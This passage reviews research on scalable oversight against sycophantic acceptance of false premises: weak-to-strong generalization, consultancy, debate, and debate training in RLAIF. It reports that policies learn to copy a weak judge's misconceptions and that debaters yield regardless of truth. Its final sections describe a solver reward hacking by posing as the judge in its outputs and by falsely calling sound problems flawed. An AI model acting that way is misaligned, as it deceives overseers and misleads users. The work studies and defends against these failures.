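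The results were much worse for reward models, whose task is closest to judging answers to a user's question. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Combining this with stopping training at the best moment brought the total to 30 or 40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels. Burns and colleagues didn't train a policy against these reward models, so they didn't test whether it would find and exploit the remaining errors.

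The performance gap recovered can also make training on weak labels look better than it is. It compares the student with the supervisor, but a developer worried about sycophantic agreement already has a policy that recognises more false premises than the judge. Suppose the policy recognises 90% of them when asked neutrally and the judge recognises 10%. If training on the judge's labels leaves the policy recognising 50%, the training has recovered half of the gap, but the policy recognises far fewer false premises than before. A similar drop occurred in chess, where strong students trained by much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without that training.

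### Errors that average out and errors that don't

If a judge's labels are right more often than not, a student that learns the general pattern in them should learn the truth and not the judge's mistakes. This works only if the mistakes have no pattern of their own.

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 premises, half of them true and half false, and gets 100 wrong. If the errors are random, no rule can predict them, so the rule that fits the labels best is the one that gives the true answer every time, which matches 900 of them. With enough examples, a capable student will learn that rule and outperform the judge.

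In the other version, 200 of the premises are about subjects unfamiliar to the judge, such as physiology, and half of those are true. The judge labels the other 800 correctly but accepts all 200, so it again makes 100 errors. Labeling every premise truthfully still matches 900 of the judge's labels, but labeling only the familiar subjects truthfully and accepting everything else matches all 1,000.

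| | Random errors | Errors tied to unfamiliar premises |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10% | 10% |
| Labels that the truth matches | 90% | 90% |
| Labels that the best-fitting rule matches | 90% | 100% |
| What that rule does with unfamiliar falsehoods | Corrects them | Accepts them |

With more data, the student gets better at finding the rule that fits the labels, which helps it in the first version and hurts it in the second.

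Burns and colleagues tested this contrast on science questions. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for each question. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. They then replaced those labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student trained on these labels was substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

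They also added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. Despite the noise, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without it. This suggests that hiring more raters won't fix the problem. If a hundred laypeople label the muscle question, their careless errors will cancel out, but a misconception they share will show up more clearly in the combined labels.

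The policy doesn't need a detailed picture of what the judge knows to match its labels better than a truthful policy would. Suppose 100 of 1,000 premises are false, and the judge recognises 10 of those and accepts everything else. A truthful policy matches 910 of the judge's labels, while a policy that accepts whatever the user assumes matches 990. The judge is right 91% of the time, but almost all of its correct labels come from accepting true premises.

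Another experiment by Burns and colleagues comes close to this situation. They added a line to each question giving the speaker's opinion of the answer, which always matched the supervisor's label. The student could now match every label by agreeing with the speaker. On average it recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss it recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80%, and the results varied widely between tasks.

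A question with a false premise also states an opinion, and a judge that accepts most premises rewards answers that agree with that opinion. The supervisor in the experiment was a small model whose opinion appeared in the prompt whether it was right or wrong, and the experiment didn't involve hidden premises. It is still the most direct evidence here that a strong model will learn to agree when agreement predicts the label, even though it could have given better answers.

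Some evidence points the other way. Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Brief training also seems to reduce this copying. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's errors, sometimes during the first pass through the training data.

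Counting on this with human judges would be risky. Burns and colleagues warn that their students had no special reason to have learned how small language models go wrong, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. This applies especially to popular misconceptions, which people repeat widely online. Yue and Vance's finding that a judge's bias against one kind of question spread to new questions also suggests this risk.

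### What newer work adds

Theoretical work since 2023 mostly supports the distinction between random and systematic error. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, training a strong model on biased weak labels is not statistically consistent, meaning that the estimate does not approach the right value as the data grow. Mixing in data from another biased source generally doesn't fix this. The paper also proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical.

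*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must be both accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right. A judge who is sure that muscle turns into fat is neither accurate nor well calibrated. The paper also proves that, for some problems with numerical answers and under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which they disagree. This does not justify trusting every student that disagrees with its judge, since a policy can also dispute sound premises.

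*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives a more detailed account of which errors a student can correct. It compares the internal representations of the strong student and its weak supervisor to find what the student can learn and the supervisor can't. The more the correct labels depend on this, the further the student falls short of its potential under weak supervision. The paper also finds that the student can correct certain kinds of supervisor error even if it overfits. So a student can sometimes correct a systematic error, but it's hard to say in advance whether a shared human misconception is one of the correctable kind.

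Removing the judge's mistakes from the training data may not be enough. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that train without labels or only on easy examples, using datasets in which another feature competed with truth. All the methods lost accuracy when the competing feature was highly *salient*, meaning prominent in the model's internal representations. Sycophancy seemed to distract the methods more than punctuation or grammatical tense did, and the paper suggests this is because sycophancy is more salient to the model. A method can therefore learn "this agrees with the user" instead of "this is true" even without labels from a biased judge.

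The simplest precaution is to train only on premises that the judge can check. This at least stops rewarding the policy for copying the judge's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried something similar by training models on easy examples with correct labels. On language tasks, large models trained this way often did well on the full range of questions. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved average performance, but performance on the hardest puzzles stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

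Other methods try to identify which labels to trust. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, which helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70 to 80%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) trains the student once, then retrains it on the examples it is most confident about. That could help if the student is still most confident about what it knows. But if it has already learned to accept whatever users assume, it may be most confident about the wrong answers.

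*Trust Functions* (2026) uses the model's internal activations to learn which weak labels to trust, on the grounds that they are a more reliable guide than its outputs. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can make a student's training fail altogether when new questions differ from those the supervisor knows. A judge with a firm misconception about an unfamiliar subject would produce such labels.

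*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using the policy's ability to simulate judges. During training, the developer varies the quality of the oversight and makes the policy's behaviour depend on it. At deployment, the developer asks for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. With false premises, the policy might learn how a layperson, a nurse and a physician would each judge the muscle answer, and then extrapolate to someone who knows everything the policy knows. The extrapolation is the weak point because the training data contain no labels from an ideal evaluator. The policy could match every training label and still take "ideal" to mean "like the best physician in the training data".

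A developer can test for judge simulation by setting aside false premises that the judge believes but specialists can refute. After training on the judge's labels, a truthful policy should correct these premises, while a judge simulator will accept them. The set should also include true premises that the judge doubts, so that a policy can't pass just by disagreeing with the judge. Even a policy that passes might be simulating a specialist, which is good enough for questions that specialists can answer, such as the one about muscle and fat, but not for questions that they can't.

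## Consultancy and debate before a weaker judge

Weak-to-strong generalization takes the judge's labels as they are and relies on the policy to learn something better from them, whereas consultancy and debate are meant to improve the labels. The policy, or several copies of it, argues before the judge, which then decides. If this works, the judge will catch false premises it would have missed on its own.

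In *consultancy*, one better-informed model argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used this set-up as a baseline, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes how it works. The judge gets a question with two possible answers, and the experimenter assigns the consultant an answer to defend, which is correct half the time. The consultant makes its case, in some versions the judge asks it questions, and the judge then picks an answer. In *open consultancy*, a term Fabien Roger introduced in 2024, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Roger intended it as a training method in which the judge states how likely the defended answer is to be right, and the consultant receives that probability as its reward.

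An assistant that accepts a user's premise is in much the same position as a consultant. In the muscle example, each detail of the made-up timeline makes the story sound more like established physiology, and nobody in the conversation argues the other side. The judge then scores the answer, as in Roger's version. But while the experimenter assigns an ordinary consultant its answer and an open consultant chooses its own, a sycophantic assistant adopts the user's.

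*Debate* adds an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In some versions, two models defend rival answers, while in others a *proposer* gives an answer and a *critic* comments on it. In either version, a model that knows physiology could tell the judge that muscle and fat are different tissues. Whether this helps depends on what the judge can do with the information.

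### What the judge is missing

The early experiments mostly used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a story and the judge couldn't, so the judge was weaker only because it lacked the text. Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in this setting. Khan and colleagues got similar results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where stronger models debated before people and weaker models. The judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate with a stronger consultant, because they agreed with it more often even when it was defending the wrong answer.

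Some of debate's advantage in these experiments probably came from having two debaters look things up in the story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested weak models as judges of stronger ones on tasks, including mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem but might not be able to solve it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports that in these tests, when no text was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when the judge and the debaters were the same model.

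The muscle question falls between these two kinds of task. As in the hidden-text tasks, the judge lacks a fact but needs no special skill to understand it. But a story contains all the relevant facts, so a genuine quotation from it can settle a dispute. When a debater says that muscle cells can't become fat cells, a judge without a reference book has only the debater's word for it. Debate may therefore work less well on false premises than on hidden-text tasks, but better than on mathematics.

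Roger's work also raises a problem with the baseline. A consultant that must defend assigned answers will argue half the time for ones it wouldn't choose, so a judge who always believes it will be right 50% of the time. If an open consultant, which chooses its own answers, is right on 75% of questions, a judge who always believes it will be right 75% of the time. A protocol can easily beat the first baseline and lose to the second, and a developer who already has a mostly accurate assistant needs to beat the second. Roger also argued that an open consultant should be trained to convince the judge before it is used as a baseline, which would make it even harder to beat. Neither Kenton and colleagues' version of open consultancy nor the one Recchia and colleagues used requires this training.

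For sycophantic agreement, though, assigned consultancy may be less artificial than it looks. If a user asks how long muscle takes to turn into fat, and the policy gives a timeline despite knowing that this doesn't happen, it is defending a claim it wouldn't have chosen but which the user has in effect assigned. The frequency is still unrealistic, because consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, and far fewer than half of users' questions are likely to contain a false premise.

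Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate. In both, the policy picks its own answer, and in debate a second model opposes it. Recchia and colleagues report that debate had no consistent overall advantage. Judges did better with debate when the policy's answer was wrong and worse when it was right. This makes debate awkward to use against false premises, because if 10% of questions have a false premise, a gain of nine percentage points in accuracy on those questions is canceled by a loss of one point on the rest.

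### Judges who trust the model

Judges usually know that the assistant is right most of the time, so they have good reason to believe it and tend to overlook evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues tested two simple remedies using questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks.

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, whereas copying its answers would have got them 75%. Reading both sides didn't significantly change overall accuracy, but it did make people less inclined to move towards the model's answer, and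 they were right more often when the model was wrong. This last result is the relevant one for false premises, but it comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance.

In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model had first given the wrong one. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by asking in several ways. A judge could test the muscle story the same way, for instance by asking separately what muscle cells are made of. Recchia and colleagues point out that this would fail with a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

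The second study gave 106 paid freelancers much more time. For each of 48 questions, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer. For each wrong answer, experts thought at least one item on the list would help a reader find the mistake. The people with lists were right 73% of the time and those without 74%. Neither group did better than they would have by simply trusting GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

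This suggests that a judge who tries to check the muscle answer by searching may do badly. Someone who searches "how long does muscle take to turn into fat" will probably find pages that share the premise. The experiment didn't examine people's searches, and its questions had no false premises, but it does suggest that a list of things to check is a poor substitute for someone who says outright that the answer is wrong.

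### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests that sort of critic against open consultancy, which makes it a fairer comparison than most. A proposer writes a solution to a problem and, in consultancy, argues for it in two rounds of speeches. In debate, a critic, another copy of the same model, also reads the solution, decides whether it agrees, and gives its reasons alongside the proposer's speeches. A weaker model, the judge, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it rejects, and the judge sees the whole problem.

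Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran the experiments on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A program can check the answers to both. The researchers scored the judge's labels by *macro-F1*. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's "incorrect" labels that are right with the share of incorrect solutions that it catches. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for correct solutions. If 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct and a judge approves them all, it is 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47 because its F1 score for incorrect solutions is zero. Macro-F1 is therefore also a good measure for false premises, where a judge can look accurate by accepting everything.

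| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone, debater / judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
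| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate therefore clearly helped with three pairs of models and made no difference with the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points, which is probably the safer estimate. On code, Elasky and colleagues also replaced the critic with a second independent consultant to test whether the extra computation explained the gain, but this didn't close the gap.

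In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the problem and solution. The judge also checked the criticism, for example by working through the code on the input that the critic said would break it. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it had little to add. Those judges also did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and tended instead to report that the two speakers disagreed.

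These conditions are more specific than "a strong debater and a weak judge". Every debater in the table was stronger than its judge and better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that wasn't enough to ensure that debate helped. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles and still benefited a lot. However, there are only five pairs, and the two conditions always held or failed together. The experiments therefore didn't test a good critic with a judge who can't check what it says, which is the combination to expect with false premises.

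The improvement came mainly from fewer false approvals. With the three successful pairs, debate lowered the share of incorrect solutions that the judge approved by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. The critics' own mistakes were also mostly approvals of incorrect solutions, and they seldom invented objections. Gemini 3 Flash did much worse in the knowledge checks on cancer questions, where it rejected two thirds of the true premises. The task may explain the difference, because a critic can look for an input that makes a program fail and has some reason to approve if it finds none, but it has no such test for a medical premise.

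Elasky and colleagues also removed everything after the opening statements. The judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases with the three successful pairs, and accuracy didn't measurably change. A developer labelling answers could therefore ask for one answer and one critique, without rebuttals, though rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters.

The successful version of debate therefore looks a lot like a knowledge check with reasons attached. Judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer who copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The argument for keeping a judge is that a critic might someday have an incentive to mislead. These critics had no such incentive, and the experiments don't show whether the judges would have noticed a misleading critic.

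### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which judges would often start out wrong, whereas programs and puzzles don't come with popular misconceptions. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Around half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The judges then had to choose between two more specific claims, such as whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for such aircraft or only funded exploratory research. The second claim makes sense only to someone who accepts the false belief.

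In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the claims in three short turns. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended whichever claim the researchers assigned. The study's 507 human judgments are spread over five experiments. In the experiment that tested debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

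It would be easy to read this as support for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, or to read that study's successes with model judges as a contradiction of Carro and colleagues' title. The designs differ too much for either:

| Study | Judges | What the judges lacked | Who decided what each side defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People and models | The text | The experimenters |
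| Kenton and colleagues | Models | The text in some tasks, ability in others | The experimenters, or the policy in the open versions |
| Recchia and colleagues | People | Specialist knowledge | The model answered freely, and some judges also saw both sides |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Models | Ability | The proposer and the critic |
| Carro and colleagues | People and models | Knowledge of the topic, and often a correct starting belief | The experimenters |

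Carro and colleagues' consultant defended the false claim in half the sessions, so a judge who always trusted it would have scored 50%. The human judges scored 48.8%, which shows that they couldn't tell when this consultant was arguing for a falsehood. Whether debate is better than an assistant that mostly tells the truth remains untested by this comparison.

The human result is also less solid than the 16-point rise suggests. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The group happened to start well below 50%, so part of the rise would have happened even if everyone had answered at random the second time. Still, debate changed far more wrong beliefs to right ones than the reverse, and judges were right more often when they were confident. Across this group and another that went on to discuss the debates together, 61.3% of the verdicts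 after the debate were right, but three quarters of the 27.6% given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right. A developer could train only on these confident verdicts, but would have to discard most of the verdicts collected.

Combining several people's verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges into small groups and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Further discussion among the judges added nothing. This is consistent with the point that extra raters can't remove a shared misconception, because these groups mixed people who held the false belief with people who didn't. In panels of identical models, voting preserved the error when most of the judges shared a false belief.

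Debate had no consistent effect on model judges. Without special instructions, most of the larger models could already answer the questions, so debate had little to add. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what random guessing would give.

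Carro and colleagues also told the models to adopt a false general belief and to give it up only for strong reasons. With this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy as a judge from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. Playing someone with a misconception is different from having one, and some of these judges may just have stayed in character. Still, a developer who plans to use a model as the judge can't assume the human results will carry over.

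### A wider gap in ability

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, and that it fails if the gap is too small or too large, but they didn't vary the gap directly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to doing so, with many pairings of weaker and stronger models in several games, including debate.

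They rated each model's general ability by its Chatbot Arena score, where a 400-point gap means that users would prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time. They then fitted curves to the results of debates and used them to estimate how often supervision would succeed, allowing for a chain of supervisors in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. With a 400-point gap, the estimate for debate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who picked a side at random, and it declined further for stronger systems.

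That discouraging number comes from the curves, and nobody ran debates across such a gap. The data behind it are more encouraging on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where stronger debaters were hardly any better at fooling judges but stronger judges were clearly better at finding the truth. If that pattern holds, the judge's own level matters more than how far it trails the debaters, and a developer would gain more from a better judge than from a weaker debater. Engels and colleagues also assigned the sides. In the open debates, Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points from a critic that could solve five times as many puzzles.

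### Debaters who give in

A judge too weak to decide between two experts might do better to let them resolve their disagreement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a protocol for this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and names the *crux*, the disputed premise or reasoning step behind the disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, for up to five turns, and the judge reads the exchange.

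In theory, this fits false premises. If one model gives a timeline for muscle turning into fat and the other says muscle doesn't turn into fat, the crux of their disagreement is the premise. An ordinary debate might never reach the premise, because debaters can win points on less important matters.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. Averaged over the conditions, the weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% of the time with ordinary debate, which is no better than choosing between the two answers at random. But judges who only read both models' independent arguments were right 57% of the time, and a judge who always sided with whichever model was stronger on that set of questions would have been right 64.6% of the time.

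The weak judge also rarely had to choose between answers, because the two models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions in every set. In the tests that tracked this, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. On more than a third of the questions, the models agreed on the wrong answer and the judge accepted it. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly trying to find the truth. If both habitually let users' premises pass, their agreement may be very weak evidence that they are right. The advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, which did slightly better when the models kept arguing.

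Their record of who changed sides shows that agreement between models can mean little. When the other model disagreed, GPT-4o gave up correct answers about 86% of the time and wrong answers about 87% of the time, so it yielded almost regardless of who was right. Kimi K2 abandoned 27% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones, so its changes of mind were some evidence of which answer was right.

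Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, treat this kind of yielding as sycophancy between debaters. They had copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B discuss quiz questions over five rounds. On a set of common-sense questions, a single Qwen model scored 85.5% and two copies in discussion scored 83.6%. When one copy started out right and the other wrong, the discussion failed to bring both to the right answer 82% of the time. That figure includes pairs that never agreed, so it overstates how often the copy that was right gave up its answer. A third copy of Qwen, acting as a judge that had to pick a side, chose the wrong one on 41% of such questions.

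Models that dropped correct answers more often also got higher scores for sycophancy (correlation 0.90). But another model assigned those scores, partly by looking for debaters who changed their answers to match the others, so some correlation was inevitable. Changing how agreeable the debaters are is a better test. Yao and colleagues wrote eight versions of the instructions, from a "troublemaker" who thinks independently to a "peacemaker" who values harmony over accuracy. Pairs of peacemakers usually did worst. Mixed pairs often did best, perhaps because a debater also has to give way when it is wrong. But the effects were small. When two copies of Qwen debated, the best and worst combinations scored less than 2 points apart on the common-sense questions.

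Giving the judge the same range of instructions made little difference to accuracy. That is mildly reassuring, but Yao and colleagues' judges were about as capable as the debaters, and there was no user for them to agree with. A weaker judge that can see what the user believes may side with whichever debater agrees with the user, because language-model evaluators tend to prefer sycophantic answers. The simplest precaution is to omit the user's message and give the judge and the critic only the premise, worded neutrally, as in a knowledge check.

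### Putting the premise up for debate

Adding a debater doesn't help if both debaters answer the question as the user asked it. Suppose a developer has two copies of the policy defend two of its answers to the muscle question. One copy argues that muscle turns into fat within three months, since former athletes look softer by then. The other replies that three months is too fast for such dense tissue and that the change takes closer to a year. The first objects that a year might be right for young people, but that older people's muscle converts sooner. Both copies take the false premise for granted throughout, so whichever side wins, the policy gets a reward for accepting it. After hearing two experts discuss the details, the judge may well be more convinced that muscle turns into fat.

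Now suppose one copy may also reject the question. It argues that muscle never turns into fat, and gives the example of a leg just out of a plaster cast, which is thinner than the other leg. If the muscle had turned into fat, the leg would have stayed about the same size or got bigger. A judge with no training in physiology can check this against experience, much as the successful judges of computer programs could check a critic's counterexample.

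A debater must be able to win by arguing that the premise is false. If the judge can only choose between "three months" and "a year", even the best critic can't get the right answer accepted. The critic in the programming experiments didn't have this problem because it could reject any solution for any reason. For users' questions, the judge would need a similar option, such as a separate verdict on whether the question makes sense.

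Permission to object may not be enough, because copies of one policy tend to behave alike. Suppose a policy challenges a certain kind of false premise 20% of the time. If two copies behaved independently, at least one would challenge it 36% of the time. But if the wording of certain questions keeps the first copy from challenging the premise, it will usually keep the second from doing so too. Two different models, or a critic that hasn't seen the user's wording, would probably challenge more of these premises.

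The developer could instead require one debater to attack the premise every time. That would bring back the trouble with assigned consultancy on the 90% or so of questions whose premises are fine. A milder instruction, to point out any false assumption, has a similar problem. If one question in ten has a false premise, a critic with the rates Wagner found for Llama-3.1-8B would raise about seven bad objections for every good one. The judge would have to uphold good objections at about seven times the rate of bad ones for even half of the upheld objections to be right. A stronger critic should do better than this small model, but in fields like medicine the judge would still have to reject many well-argued but wrong objections.

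No published experiment seems to test debate on users' false premises before a judge who can't recognise them. The closest are Carro and colleagues' debates and those that Engels and colleagues ran on popular misconceptions. In both, the experimenters made sure that one debater would argue for the truth. Carro and colleagues also required each debater to stay consistent with a general view of the topic, so one debater always had to argue, for example, that supersonic airliners have existed. With a real user's question, nothing guarantees that a debater will argue for the truth, so a developer also needs to know whether one would raise the objection unprompted.

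A direct test could mix existing false-premise questions, such as those from CREPE or *Cancer-Myth*, with a realistic number of sound ones. The proposer would see the user's wording, and the critic could attack the premise, the answer or neither. The judges would be people who had failed to spot the false premises on their own. The comparison should include open consultancy and a judge who gets only the policy's verdict on the premise. If judges do no better with the critic's reasons than with that verdict, the developer could run the cheaper knowledge check instead.

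## Training the policy through debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models as well as to question them. In the experiments above, the debaters were not trained on the judge's verdict. A developer can instead use that verdict as a reward. If the policy loses reward whenever a copy of itself exposes a false premise in its answer, it may learn to correct the premise when it first answers. After training, users would get the corrected answer without a critic or a judge.

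Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates. Two copies defended assigned answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, and each copy's reward was the judge's confidence in its side. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Rebuttals mattered little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. A user with a false premise needs the policy to give better answers of its own, but the study couldn't show whether debate training achieves this, because the experimenters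 assigned the answers.

### From votes to rewards

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by doing the task better.

One policy plays both solver and critic. The solver gets a mathematics problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution with a final answer. The critic reads the solution, also reasons privately, and writes a short critique. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, then judges whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times because its verdict can vary between attempts. The solver's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

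Suppose six of the eight votes go to the solver, so the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a second critique of the same solution, the critic points to a mistake and wins four of those six votes, so the solver gets 0.25 and the critic 0.75. Training makes critiques like the second one more common and solutions that lose votes in this way rarer. To work out which turn deserves the credit, Kenton and colleagues pick one turn at random, keep everything before it fixed, and have the policy write several versions of it. The debate then continues separately from each version and ends in its own vote.

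The reward never depends on the correct answers, which the researchers use only to measure results. The training also doesn't require an honest critic. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer at deployment.

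### Accuracy and the judge over training

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, and half were set aside for testing. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that but soon passed it.

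Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a single-player baseline, in which the same judge votes on the solution without a critique, and with training on the correct answers, which serves as a rough ceiling. They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

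*TP* and *FN* count the correct solutions that the judge approves and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* count the wrong ones that it approves and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In an invented example of hacking, 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct. At first the judge approves 650 of those and 90 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.66. The solver then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge approves 680 correct solutions and 240 wrong ones. Its approval rate rises from 74% to 92%, although no more solutions are correct, and the MCC falls to 0.29.

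Similarly, the single-player baseline's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on test problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

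Debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap, or 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the baseline and the ceiling. Burns and colleagues instead measured the gap from the supervisor's own accuracy. On that scale, the judge alone would recover 56% and debate 76%.

The two-point gain is small. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. It is more useful that accuracy held, because a developer can find the peak only by checking against correct answers, and a developer who had those wouldn't need the judge. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and about half of each batch for the critic, so slower learning may explain some of the delay before reward hacking.

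The transcripts suggest that debate and the baseline differed in more than speed. In the baseline, the solver learned to write comments posing as another participant, such as the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the comments didn't become common, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

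Another of the baseline's tricks is more worrying for false premises. The solver sometimes claimed that the problem itself was flawed, which is the mathematical equivalent of telling a user that a sound question has a false premise. It still did this occasionally in debate, even though it was told in those runs that every question was solvable.

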